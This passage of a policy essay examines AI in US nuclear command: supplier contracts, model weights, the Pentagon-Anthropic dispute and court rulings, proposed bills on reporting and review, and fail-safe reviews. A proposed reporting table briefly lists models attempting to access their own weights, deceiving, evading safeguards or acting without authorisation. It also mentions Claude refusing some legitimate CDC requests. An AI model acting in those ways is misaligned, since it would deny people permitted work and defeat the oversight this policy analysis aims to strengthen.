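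A nuclear warning centre might depend on such a company without having a contract with it. The example launch classifier would probably come from a traditional defence contractor, because it needs classified sensor data. But defence contractors also sell the government products that contain Claude, Anthropic's AI model, or were made with its help, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If the contractor used Claude only to write the classifier's code, losing access would slow future updates. If the product used Claude to turn each score into a sentence on the officers' display, the officers would stop getting those sentences as soon as access ended.

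### Hosting, weights and updates

A contract has to specify whose computers run the model. On a closed military network, the company cannot see what officers ask, which protects secrets but means the company learns little about how its model fails in use. The product also becomes less useful to the state. One American official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to email.

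The contract must also specify who holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A government with its own copy can keep running the model if the company goes bankrupt or loses its data centre, so a copy seems close to essential for a command post that must survive an attack. Handing over a copy increases the company's risk, because thieves could steal its most valuable asset from a network it does not guard. The company also loses the power to switch the model off. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic hands its model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and cannot then alter it or shut it down. Permission to use the copy may still end with the contract, so the contract should state how long the government may keep running it.

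Updating AI models raises fewer problems than updating ordinary software. Anthropic leaves a deployed Claude model unchanged and trains a new one to replace it. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each new model before approving it for operations. This suits nuclear command, since a certificate should cover one particular version. But the state gives up quick improvements, and the company may have to support a model it would rather retire.

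Withdrawal is harder to plan for, as the Pentagon found when it decided to remove Claude. In early March 2026 it gave its offices 180 days to do so. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. A warning centre would need longer if it had to repeat crew tests and a live-data trial with the replacement. The notice period in a contract should therefore be at least as long as the tests and trial take.

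Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute with Anthropic. Having several suppliers gives the government bargaining power and a replacement if one leaves. But a replacement is useful in an emergency only if it has already passed the same tests. In the crisis game described earlier, models from three companies used nuclear weapons at different rates, so changing suppliers could change the advice.

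### Limits on use

A company can limit how its AI is used through the model's training, software that detects and blocks certain requests, or contract terms. The commercial version of Claude has all three. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has the training and contract limits, but its monitoring software can only record risk scores, not block requests, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

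Technical limits let the company enforce its policy, but they can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. A nuclear planner who asked about the effects of a warhead might also be refused, perhaps during a crisis. Contractual limits avoid this problem, but the company then has to trust the customer to follow them, because it cannot see the customer's work.

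The Pentagon wants no limits on its use of commercial AI beyond the law, and Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. This makes the exact content of the law very important for nuclear command, because a supplier with this clause has no contractual ground to object if the Pentagon drops a policy against a lawful practice.

### What the company must report

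The supplier may learn of a fault long before its customers do. In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed making contractors report such discoveries. The bill, Gillibrand (2026), in *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would add a reporting clause to the Pentagon's contracts with companies that provide frontier models, meaning large general-purpose models that the defence secretary designates as significant for national security. It would set the following deadlines for a first report, counted from the company's discovery:

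| What the company discovers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Theft of the model's weights or unauthorised access to them, including attempts by the model itself | 72 hours |
| A foreign adversary's attempt to get into systems or obtain secrets | 72 hours |
| A compromised supplier of software, hardware, cloud services or data | 72 hours |
| Poisoned training data, or tampering with safety filters, tests or updates | 72 hours |
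| A serious vulnerability, a backdoor or a failure of access controls | 7 days |
| Worrying behaviour the company had not disclosed, such as deception, evading safeguards or acting without authorisation | 7 days |

The clause would go into new contracts from 30 days after the bill became law, and into existing ones within 90 days. Each report would have to assess the effect on military missions and describe what the company had done about the problem. The reports would give the government information that only the supplier has. They could also damage the company's reputation and expose its trade secrets, although the bill requires the secretary to protect confidential information.

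The longer deadline for reporting behaviour is generally sensible, because a company may need several days to find out whether a strange output was an accident or part of a pattern. But a week is a long time for a model that summarises missile warnings. If the company found that the model sometimes left out the second of two conflicting sensor reports, officers could rely on its summaries for another week before the Pentagon heard about the problem.

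They might wait even longer, because the first report goes to the under secretary for research and engineering. The bill lists the offices that must then receive it, including the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and Cyber Command, but not STRATCOM. The secretary could add STRATCOM, but the bill sets no deadline for passing reports on within the department, though Congress would have to be told within seven days of the first report. For nuclear uses, the contract could require the company to warn the operating command directly and immediately.

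The bill may also fail to cover the example classifier. A narrow program for scoring missile tracks is probably not a frontier model, so its maker would not have to report unless it also supplied one. Reporting also runs mainly from companies to the government. Officers would probably be the first to notice odd behaviour on a closed network, but the rules do not require the Pentagon to tell the company, which may be the only party able to explain it.

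### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for military work barred "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The California court found that the Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security risk.

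In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for general use. The department asked for permission to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance.

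On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were understandable but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop its limits on Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that the company was both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei later said that the Pentagon had offered compromise wording with exceptions such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate", according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Such an exception would have left the decision with the Pentagon.

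Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Hegseth also barred all military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. The formal finding that Anthropic was a supply chain risk followed on 3 March. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

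Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different statutes, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the first statute. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

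On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the case under the second statute. It held that the department "had ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

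The government's original concern, which Michael raised in March, was that Anthropic could disable or change Claude in the middle of an operation. After the company showed that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a corrupted new version. That is technically possible, and no set of tests can rule out every hidden behaviour. But any supplier, or a spy on its staff, could do the same, and the government conceded in California that Claude itself was no riskier than other opaque models. The case against Anthropic therefore depended on whether the government could trust the company. At the hearing in May, two of the appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and lost trust in the supplier were reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A nuclear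 command should not depend on trusting any company in this way. It can test every version and keep the last approved one running until the next has passed.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, but it had not decided by 20 November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

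### Whether nuclear scenarios came up

In early December 2025, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were approaching the United States and its models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack.

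*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, places the conversation in January and describes the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile. In this version, a defence official paraphrased Amodei's answer as an invitation to call and work something out. Anthropic called the account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defence.

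Court papers support the earlier date and part of the Pentagon's story. Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December to call in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the company's limits. This is one participant's account, written during the lawsuit. Both versions could be partly true if Anthropic first proposed case-by-case exceptions and later granted a general one for missile defence. A telephone call would be useless as a safeguard with missiles minutes away, so the general exception was the only workable answer.

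The question was about shooting missiles down, and none of these accounts describes a request to use Claude for nuclear warning or for ordering a launch. Neither of Anthropic's two limits mentions nuclear weapons. The limit on lethal autonomous warfare would presumably cover a launch without human involvement, but probably not a model that summarised warnings for a president.

The dispute produced a new statement of nuclear policy. A senior defence official told the Post that a human remains in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". This confirms that the present administration kept the commitment to have a human in the loop, but it is worded more narrowly than the 2022 version, which also covers actions that inform the president's decision.

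### What other companies have accepted

Anthropic's competitors gave the Pentagon more of what it wanted, though reports differ on how much. On 21 February, Fortune (2026) wrote that only Elon Musk's xAI had let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, while OpenAI and Google kept restrictions. Six days later, officials told the Post that the other leading companies had accepted the "all lawful purposes" principle for unclassified work, and that xAI had also signed a deal for classified systems. The reports may be consistent if OpenAI and Google had accepted the principle only for unclassified work.

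OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked internal memo as "safety theater". Amodei was criticising a direct competitor on the day his own company lost the government's business, so the remark is weak evidence of how well the layer works. If the layer is software that can block requests, it could enforce a limit that Anthropic's contract only stated. But whoever maintained that software would have more influence over a working military system than Anthropic had.

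By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were in use on the Maven system. Michael said that users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but these comments don't cover how often the models are wrong.

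OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the nuclear weapons laboratories access to their models. After Trump's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, told its teams to pause work that used Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The interruption shows how quickly a political dispute can remove a tool from nuclear work for reasons unrelated to its performance there, although it did not affect the warning network.

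### Who should set the limits

Hegseth holds that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the armed forces fight, within the law, and that a supplier has no say. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Michael accused Anthropic of trying to "impose on Americans their corporate laws". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

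This argument is especially strong for nuclear command because officers cannot consult a company during an attack, and a centre using models from four suppliers could face four different usage policies. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Amodei accepts part of this argument and has written that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

The argument for letting a company refuse a sale is that it knows its product's weaknesses. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's proposals came from studying how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. If a company knows that its model drops details from long reports, it should be able to refuse to sell it for summarising missile warnings. The buyer may not have found the fault, and the model could be certified on incomplete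 tests that missed it.

But unreliability justifies only some refusals. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly because Claude might collect more than its user intended, and partly because it considered such surveillance wrong and the law out of date. Greater accuracy would resolve the first concern but make the second more pressing. A company's judgement of a model's reliability can also be mistaken or outdated, and the military may have test results the company has never seen.

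The two positions overlap. Thayer accepts that companies may refuse to sell, Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it change supplier. The remaining dispute is over whether a company may keep conditions after a sale, and what the government may do to a company that insists on them. Seventeen former officials warned the appeals court that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's October 2026 article on their legal brief.

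That threat matters for nuclear safety because the government needs its suppliers to be candid. A company that expects to lose all its defence business for saying a model is not ready has a strong reason to keep quiet. The Gillibrand bill would have the same problem because it relies on companies to recognise and report worrying behaviour in their own products.

A better arrangement for nuclear command would draw on the supplier's knowledge but leave authority with the government. Before the sale, the company would state in writing which uses it considers unreliable and why. The official who certifies the system would have to answer each point, and the company could still decline the contract without punishment. Once the company and the official had signed, no one would need the company's permission during an operation. This would deal with objections about reliability, such as Anthropic's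 to autonomous weapons, but not with disagreements about what the law should allow. For those, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* proposes that legislators write limits into the defence act for fiscal year 2027, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

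## What legislatures and independent reviewers can forbid, require and inspect

The American defence act for fiscal year 2027 was the most likely place for new limits on military AI, but in early December 2026 it was not yet law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, based on the bill it had reported in June and the one the House of Representatives had passed in July. The Senate's own bill had stalled. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a motion to begin debating it failed on 14 July, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60. Both houses still had to pass the negotiated text, and the president had to sign it.

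The committee's announcement does not list the provisions, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the Senate's section on AI survived the negotiations. The research and testing title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on the Pentagon's test office and a pilot programme on data security for AI systems, but Congress usually puts nuclear provisions in a later title. The Senate's ban on AI launch decisions remains a proposal unless a signed act contains it.

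### From a statement of policy to a ban

The clearest text already in force is *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, from December 2024. It begins with a non-binding "sense of Congress" that AI could help secure U.S. early-warning and communications networks, make planning more efficient and improve models of how nuclear weapons work, provided that officials take particular care. It then states a national policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The policy mentions the functioning of weapons, the checks that show an order is genuine, and the "principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

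Section 1638's principle of positive human action, meaning a deliberate act by a person, applies only to carrying out a decision. If the example launch classifier gave a false alarm and the president ordered retaliation because of it, a missile crew turning its keys would satisfy the principle. The human-in-the-loop commitment of 2022 is broader, because it also covers actions that inform the president's decision. Section 1638 also names no official to certify compliance and requires no test or report. An American copy of Russia's Perimeter that launched without any human act would still contradict the section, and a member of Congress could cite it to oppose funding for such a system.

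In 2023 Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and two colleagues, one of them a Republican, proposed a bill to deny federal money for using an autonomous weapon without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for a launch. Congress did not pass it. A funding ban is easier to enforce than a statement of policy because auditors can trace spending. But the bill would probably not have covered a program that ranks targets for a human planner, since such a program is not an autonomous weapon.

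Several U.S. senators returned to the subject in June 2026. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 2 June, and Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) on 8 June. The Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's Republican majority accepted language that largely follows the Coons and Reed bill.

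The table compares the five texts by what they would forbid.

| Text | Legal force | What it rules out | AI that selects nuclear targets | AI that shapes a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 (2024) | Law, but only a statement of policy | Compromising safeguards, including human action in carrying out an order | Not covered | Not covered |
| Markey and Lieu (2023) | Never passed | Money for an autonomous weapon that launches or targets nuclear weapons without meaningful human control | Covered only if part of such a weapon | Not covered |
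| Coons and Reed (2026) | Bill | Using AI "for the decision to initiate the launch" | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Senate committee (2026) | Draft of the defence act | The same, and the decision to detonate | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| Gillibrand (2026) | Bill | Using AI to select nuclear targets, or to carry out a launch or detonation | Covered | Not covered |

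Two rows are marked "probably" because the bill's ban on using AI "for" the decision can be read in two ways. Under the narrow reading it covers only software that makes the decision, while under the broad one it also covers a model that advises the president whether to retaliate, and perhaps a classifier whose score starts the discussion. Pentagon lawyers would have good reason to prefer the narrow reading, because the same bill makes it policy to "maximize uses" of AI. The bill's sponsors could settle the matter by adding a sentence on whether the ban covers advice.

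Gillibrand's ban has the opposite gap. It covers choosing the targets and carrying out the launch, but not the decision to launch. Another section makes it policy that AI may not replace accountable human judgment in decisions about the use of force, but a model that recommended retaliation and left officers to choose the targets would not clearly break the ban. Combining her wording with that of Coons and Reed would cover all three steps.

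A ban on target selection also raises problems of definition. The definition of AI that both bills borrow from a 2020 law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. Read literally, that could include planning software that has matched weapons to targets for years. Officials would also have to decide whether a program that finds a mobile missile launcher in satellite images has selected a target or only identified one, and the ban would lose much of its effect if they called it identification.

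Both 2026 bans also bind the Defense Department or its secretary, whereas the president decides whether to launch. The bans would limit the tools the department supplies, but they would not cover a White House adviser who asked a commercial chatbot how the enemy was likely to react.

None of the five texts clearly forbids AI in warning systems, and a complete ban would be hard to justify because computers have filtered radar and satellite data since the Cold War. The approval procedures in the bills therefore matter more for the classifier than the bans do.

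### Review before development and before fielding

Coons and Reed would require the under secretary for research and engineering to review a system twice, first before it enters prototyping or formal development. In that review, the under secretary would have to verify that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and limits the likelihood and consequences of failure, that lawyers have done a preliminary review, and that there are plans for realistic testing, including against an adversary's likely actions.

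The second review comes before fielding, and the under secretary must consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By then the Pentagon would need to have shown that the training, procedures and displays work, and to have updated the legal review. It would also need a way to detect changes in the system's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. This last requirement would suit the classifier, because a warning centre that monitored changes in use might notice that officers had stopped opening the sensor data for low-scoring tracks.

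Other requirements fit the classifier badly because the drafters had weapons in mind. The under secretary must check that the system completes its "engagements" within a set time and area and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, but a warning classifier does not engage targets. The bill does not require anyone to establish who chose the cut-off score or whether satellite and radar data remain separate. It also sorts AI capabilities into two levels of risk, and the classifier would belong in the higher one if its failure severely affected the warning mission. But the only additional step the bill requires at the higher level is a privacy assessment, which would not help judge missile tracks.

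A verification lasts three years, after which the system must be reviewed again. This is an advantage over a single approval, but the bill also treats a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system as verified. A program manager could plausibly describe each retrained version of the classifier that way, even if many small updates had together changed how it handled hundreds of events. If the three years ran from the original verification, a manager who retrained the classifier monthly could update it 36 times before the next review. The law would need to define how much a model's outputs may change before the model no longer counts as substantially similar.

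The choice of reviewer is also a problem, because the Coons and Reed bill gives the final decision in both reviews to one under secretary, who also supervises the Pentagon's AI office, which has orders to speed up adoption. The Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons divides approval among several senior officials. The Arms Control Association describes the committee's version as putting the directive's review process into law, so it may restore the other officials' role.

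### Whether the exception releases NC3 software

The Coons and Reed bill may not apply to nuclear warning, because it exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A classifier in a warning centre fits the bill's definition of autonomy because it scores tracks automatically, but it is not a weapon. On this reading, it would be exempt from both reviews and the three-year limit.

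A system granted the exception would also be exempt from independent testing, because the bill instructs the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation to test every system covered by the bill's general policy, and the exception removes a system from that policy. The exceptions do not lift the ban on AI launch decisions.

A good argument supports the opposite reading. The list of exceptions describes its contents as categories of autonomous weapon systems, so an exception for things that are not weapons contradicts the list's own introduction. The bill also repeatedly requires review of "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons. If the exception exempted everything that is not a weapon, those words would apply to almost nothing, and lawyers normally avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. A purely advisory program also may not even count as semi-autonomous,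 because a person takes every action.

The second reading is probably closer to what the sponsors wanted, but the program manager and the Pentagon's lawyers would interpret the law first, and they could choose the reading that saves a year of reviews. A court would be unlikely to correct them, because the system would be secret and few people could show that it had harmed them.

A short addition could remove the doubt by excluding from the exception any software whose output appears on a nuclear warning display, changes a nuclear strike plan or helps to carry a nuclear order. The exclusion would apply to the classifier as soon as an engineer connected it to the warning centre, even if the Pentagon had bought it for missile defence.

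### Written approval and notice to Congress

Gillibrand's bill would regulate a list of "high-consequence" uses of AI. Before the military put one into operation, an official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman would have to determine in writing that it meets the bill's minimum requirements. As far as appropriate to the use, these are realistic testing, a legal and policy review, a record of the intended use and known faults, clear procedures for overriding the system, a fallback if it fails, logs for investigators, continuous monitoring and suitable training.

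The bill also requires an accountable person, or chain of people, for each approved use. They must be able in practice to pause or stop the system and must have, as far as is technically feasible, the information needed to understand its important outputs. For the classifier, the information requirement would support keeping the raw satellite and radar tracks on the officers' screens.

The classifier might not be on the list. The bill defines high-consequence uses as those the secretary designates, including "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications" (NC3). But the categories the secretary must designate mention nuclear weapons only for selecting targets and carrying out a launch or detonation. Warning software could fall under a final category for systems whose failure might cause deaths, strategic surprise or major mission failure, but the secretary decides what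 belongs there. A secretary in a hurry could argue that a classifier that only informs officers does not belong. Adding NC3 to the mandatory categories would close the gap.

The bill is also inconsistent about targeting. One section requires approval for AI that selects nuclear targets, but a later section forbids the department to use AI for that purpose. The prohibition should prevail, because an official cannot approve what the law forbids, and the approval requirement for targeting would then have nothing to apply to. It might be a fallback in case other senators removed the ban during negotiations, although nothing in the bill indicates this.

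The secretary must notify the Armed Services committees of both houses at least 15 days before the first operational deployment of a category of high-consequence AI. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice may come up to 48 hours after deployment, with an explanation. The exception delays only the notice, so a senior official must still approve the deployment in writing beforehand. That matters in a nuclear crisis, when commanders may be especially eager to use a new tool that testers have had little time to examine.

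The word "category" weakens the procedure because, once the Pentagon had notified Congress about AI for missile warning, it could apparently deploy a second, quite different classifier without another notice. The 15 days are also too few for committee staff to repeat any serious test, though they could read the testing summary, see who was accountable and ask for a briefing. To stop the deployment, the committees would have to persuade the secretary, or persuade the rest of Congress to change the law or withhold money, because their objection alone would not block it.

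Gillibrand's bill is much stricter about autonomous weapons outside its exceptions. The Pentagon could ask to field such a weapon, but Congress would have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission. If a committee did not act within 20 days, the resolution would move forward without it, and the Senate could debate it for no more than ten hours. Permission would expire after three years. If Congress did nothing, the weapon could not be fielded, whereas the notice procedure lets AI go into service unless Congress acts.

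Coons and Reed propose a rule between notice and full approval. The secretary could exempt certain unsupervised weapons from review after finding them safer and more reliable than supervised ones, but only if no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. Courts might strike down a single committee's veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one house of Congress cannot overrule the executive on its own. A binding decision must pass both houses and go to the president. Congress could avoid this problem by using a joint resolution.

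Requiring approval by joint resolution would be sensible for anything close to automated launch. It would be excessive for a maintenance tool and awkward for a classified warning system, which the resolution would have to name. Written approval and a notice for each new system, not just each category, would suit the warning system better.

### What existing law already requires

Congress has also passed binding rules on military AI in general, some of which might apply to nuclear systems. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, an Institute for Law & AI analysis, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. One provision orders a team led by the Pentagon's AI office to write a standard method for assessing the department's AI models, with levels that depend on the risk of each use.

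The law requires assessments only of "major" systems, defined as those that at least 500 people in the department use each year. A general chatbot easily meets that threshold. A classifier used only by a warning centre's five crews of 20 officers would have 100 users and fall below it. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have few users, and recommend that Congress ask how the Pentagon will assess them. In nuclear command, the number of users is a poor guide to which systems need assessment, because the consequences of an error depend on who the users are.

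The timetable is also slow for a technology that changes from month to month. The team has until June 2027 to finish its method and until January 2028, about two years after the law passed, to assess the major systems.

Another section requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, co-chaired by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 on how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern advanced AI, including guardrails that keep appropriate decisions with people. The co-chairs have enough authority to deal with the gaps in nuclear warning, but the law gives the committee no staff or budget of its own and requires only quarterly meetings. As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee by the April deadline.

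Congress has gradually required the Pentagon to report more about autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing whenever the Pentagon changes its directive on them, the 2025 act requires yearly reports on approvals and deployments, and the 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver. These requirements would not apply to the classifier because the directive does not cover it. Legislators could take the same gradual approach to nuclear software, first requiring a yearly list of every AI tool connected to NC3, then adding stricter duties once they knew which tools were connected.

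### Money, auditors and the test office

When the Pentagon ignores a reporting duty, Congress's most direct response is to withhold money, and recently it has targeted officials' travel funding. The Senate committee's bill would withhold 15% of the authorised travel funding for the Air Force secretary's office until the Air Force delivers a plan for maintaining Minuteman III missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026). The law had already required that plan a year earlier. The bill would also restrict travel by the under secretary for research and engineering until the department delivers an independent report on space-based missile interceptors.

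In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees such restrictions as part of a wider effort by lawmakers to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The restrictions inconvenience an official without taking equipment from a warning crew, which makes them a suitable penalty for a missing AI test report. They also suggest that Congress often has to repeat its requests.

The committee's bill would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, review the status and cost of the Golden Dome missile shield. Auditors might find an AI tool built for missile defence that could later feed into nuclear warning. But the bill would also end the GAO's yearly reports on how the Missile Defense Agency buys its equipment. A single review of one programme would be a poor substitute, because yearly reports let auditors see what has changed.

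An auditor can easily establish that a programme is two years late, but to find out whether officers rely too much on a classifier, the auditor would need security clearance, access to the logs and someone who understands the model. The Senate committee's draft would help a little by creating a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and by requiring records of how covered systems select targets. But if the law kept its exception for systems that are not weapons, the Pentagon might not have to include NC3 software in either set of records.

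The Pentagon's test office would do the most technical work. It is separate from the offices that buy weapons, so its director has less reason than a program manager to want a good result. The committee's draft would make the director responsible for ensuring that covered AI systems work in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. But the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Congress could reject the cut. If it accepted both the cut and the new duty, the office would probably have to rely on tests that the program offices designed and ran.

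Congress can write nuclear rules that are easy to check. Existing law forbids the Pentagon from reducing its deployed intercontinental missiles below 400 or lowering their alert level, and the committee's bill would reinforce that. A requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is harder to check because inspectors cannot count judgment as they can count missiles in silos.

By requiring those missiles to stay on alert, Congress also rules out scrapping them, which is one of the main alternatives to faster warning. Legislators who worry about AI shortening the time for decisions could reconsider that law as well as write new ones about AI.

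### Fail-safe reviews

A certificate covers one version of one system, and the people who sign it don't have to consider whether a training tape, a new data link and a tired crew could together produce a false warning. A fail-safe review is meant to examine such combinations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) defines it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how to keep nuclear and related systems safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

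US Defence Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a fail-safe review in 1990, and the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick led it. Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022, covering the weapons, the command and communications network, and the systems that warn of an attack. The two orders came about three decades apart, a long gap for reviews that are meant to be periodic. More is public about the second review's mandate than about its findings, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the reviewers looked at machine learning.

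In September 2026 the NTI's Isabelle Williams called for new reviews that deal specifically with AI in every nuclear-armed country. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system behaves largely as its designers intended, that people make the central judgments and that engineers can test the technology adequately. Williams argues that AI may undermine all three assumptions. She also wants reviewers to look beyond nuclear command, because AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and the wider information environment could change how leaders see a threat.

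The argument is strong where it concerns links between systems. The certificates for the example classifier and for a language model that summarises intelligence might both be accurate. But a fail-safe reviewer could discover that officers use the summary to decide whether to believe the classifier's score, and that the same satellite image went into both. Neither certifying official would have had a reason to look for that.

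The proposal is weaker on how governments should carry it out. A useful AI review would probably have these parts:

- The reviewers list every AI tool that feeds NC3, including tools that belong to intelligence agencies or conventional forces.
- They trace the data behind each warning or option, looking for sources that supposedly independent checks share.
- They watch crews at work and interview them without their commanders present.
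- They compare the software in use with the version that an official certified.
- A named official must accept each recommendation or explain in writing why not.

The interviews could reveal officers' unofficial workarounds, which an inspector who read only the manuals would miss. The last item gives the review some force, since a secretary can otherwise ignore the report.

Independent reviewers are hard to find when almost everyone with the right clearance has worked for the nuclear forces or hopes to sell to them. A government could form a review panel of retired officers, safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power, and AI specialists from outside the programme, and clear the members who lack clearance. Because clearances take time, it would make sense to keep a small group permanently cleared instead of assembling a new one for each review.

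A full review every few years would also lag behind changes to the software. The reviewers could examine the whole system every five years and, in between, look only at new data links, new uses and major updates. That would keep the work manageable, provided the warning centre had to tell them about those changes.

The need for secrecy is a serious objection to such a review, because its report would describe the weak points of a country's nuclear forces and be more valuable to a spy than almost any single design document. The details should therefore stay classified, but a government can publish the review's scope, its end date, the reviewers' names and the number of recommendations officials accepted without revealing those weak points.

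Leaders in countries without strong parliaments might still want a review. A Russian or Chinese leader who wants strict control has an interest in knowing whether a model could mislead the missile forces. The reviewers could come from outside those forces and report directly to the leader, which could make them independent of the officers who run the equipment, though not of the state. France's inspector of nuclear weapons already has a similar position, and the president could add AI to the inspector's checks without new legislation.

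### What the British and French parliaments can see

No known British or French law requires ministers to notify parliament before AI enters nuclear command. Members of the British Parliament rely mainly on questions, which ministers can decline to answer if they concern nuclear operations, and on committees, whose recommendations do not bind ministers. The National Audit Office examines spending on Parliament's behalf. Its audits can reveal that a nuclear programme costs too much or is running late, but they are unlikely to reveal what a particular algorithm does.

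French deputies and senators vote on the defence budget, which in principle gives them more leverage than asking a parliamentary question. But a classifier could be a small part of a communications programme, as in the United States, and a legislator would have to reject or cut the whole programme to stop it. Few would do that when they could only suspect that the software existed.

Both parliaments could learn more by asking about procedure. A minister can reasonably refuse to say whether a warning centre uses machine learning, but would find it harder to justify refusing to say which official would have to approve such a tool, whether that official's office also buys it, or when independent reviewers last examined the command system. The answers would tell an adversary very little, and if the minister did not know who the official was, that would itself be important for Parliament to know.

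### Whether legislators know enough and act fast enough

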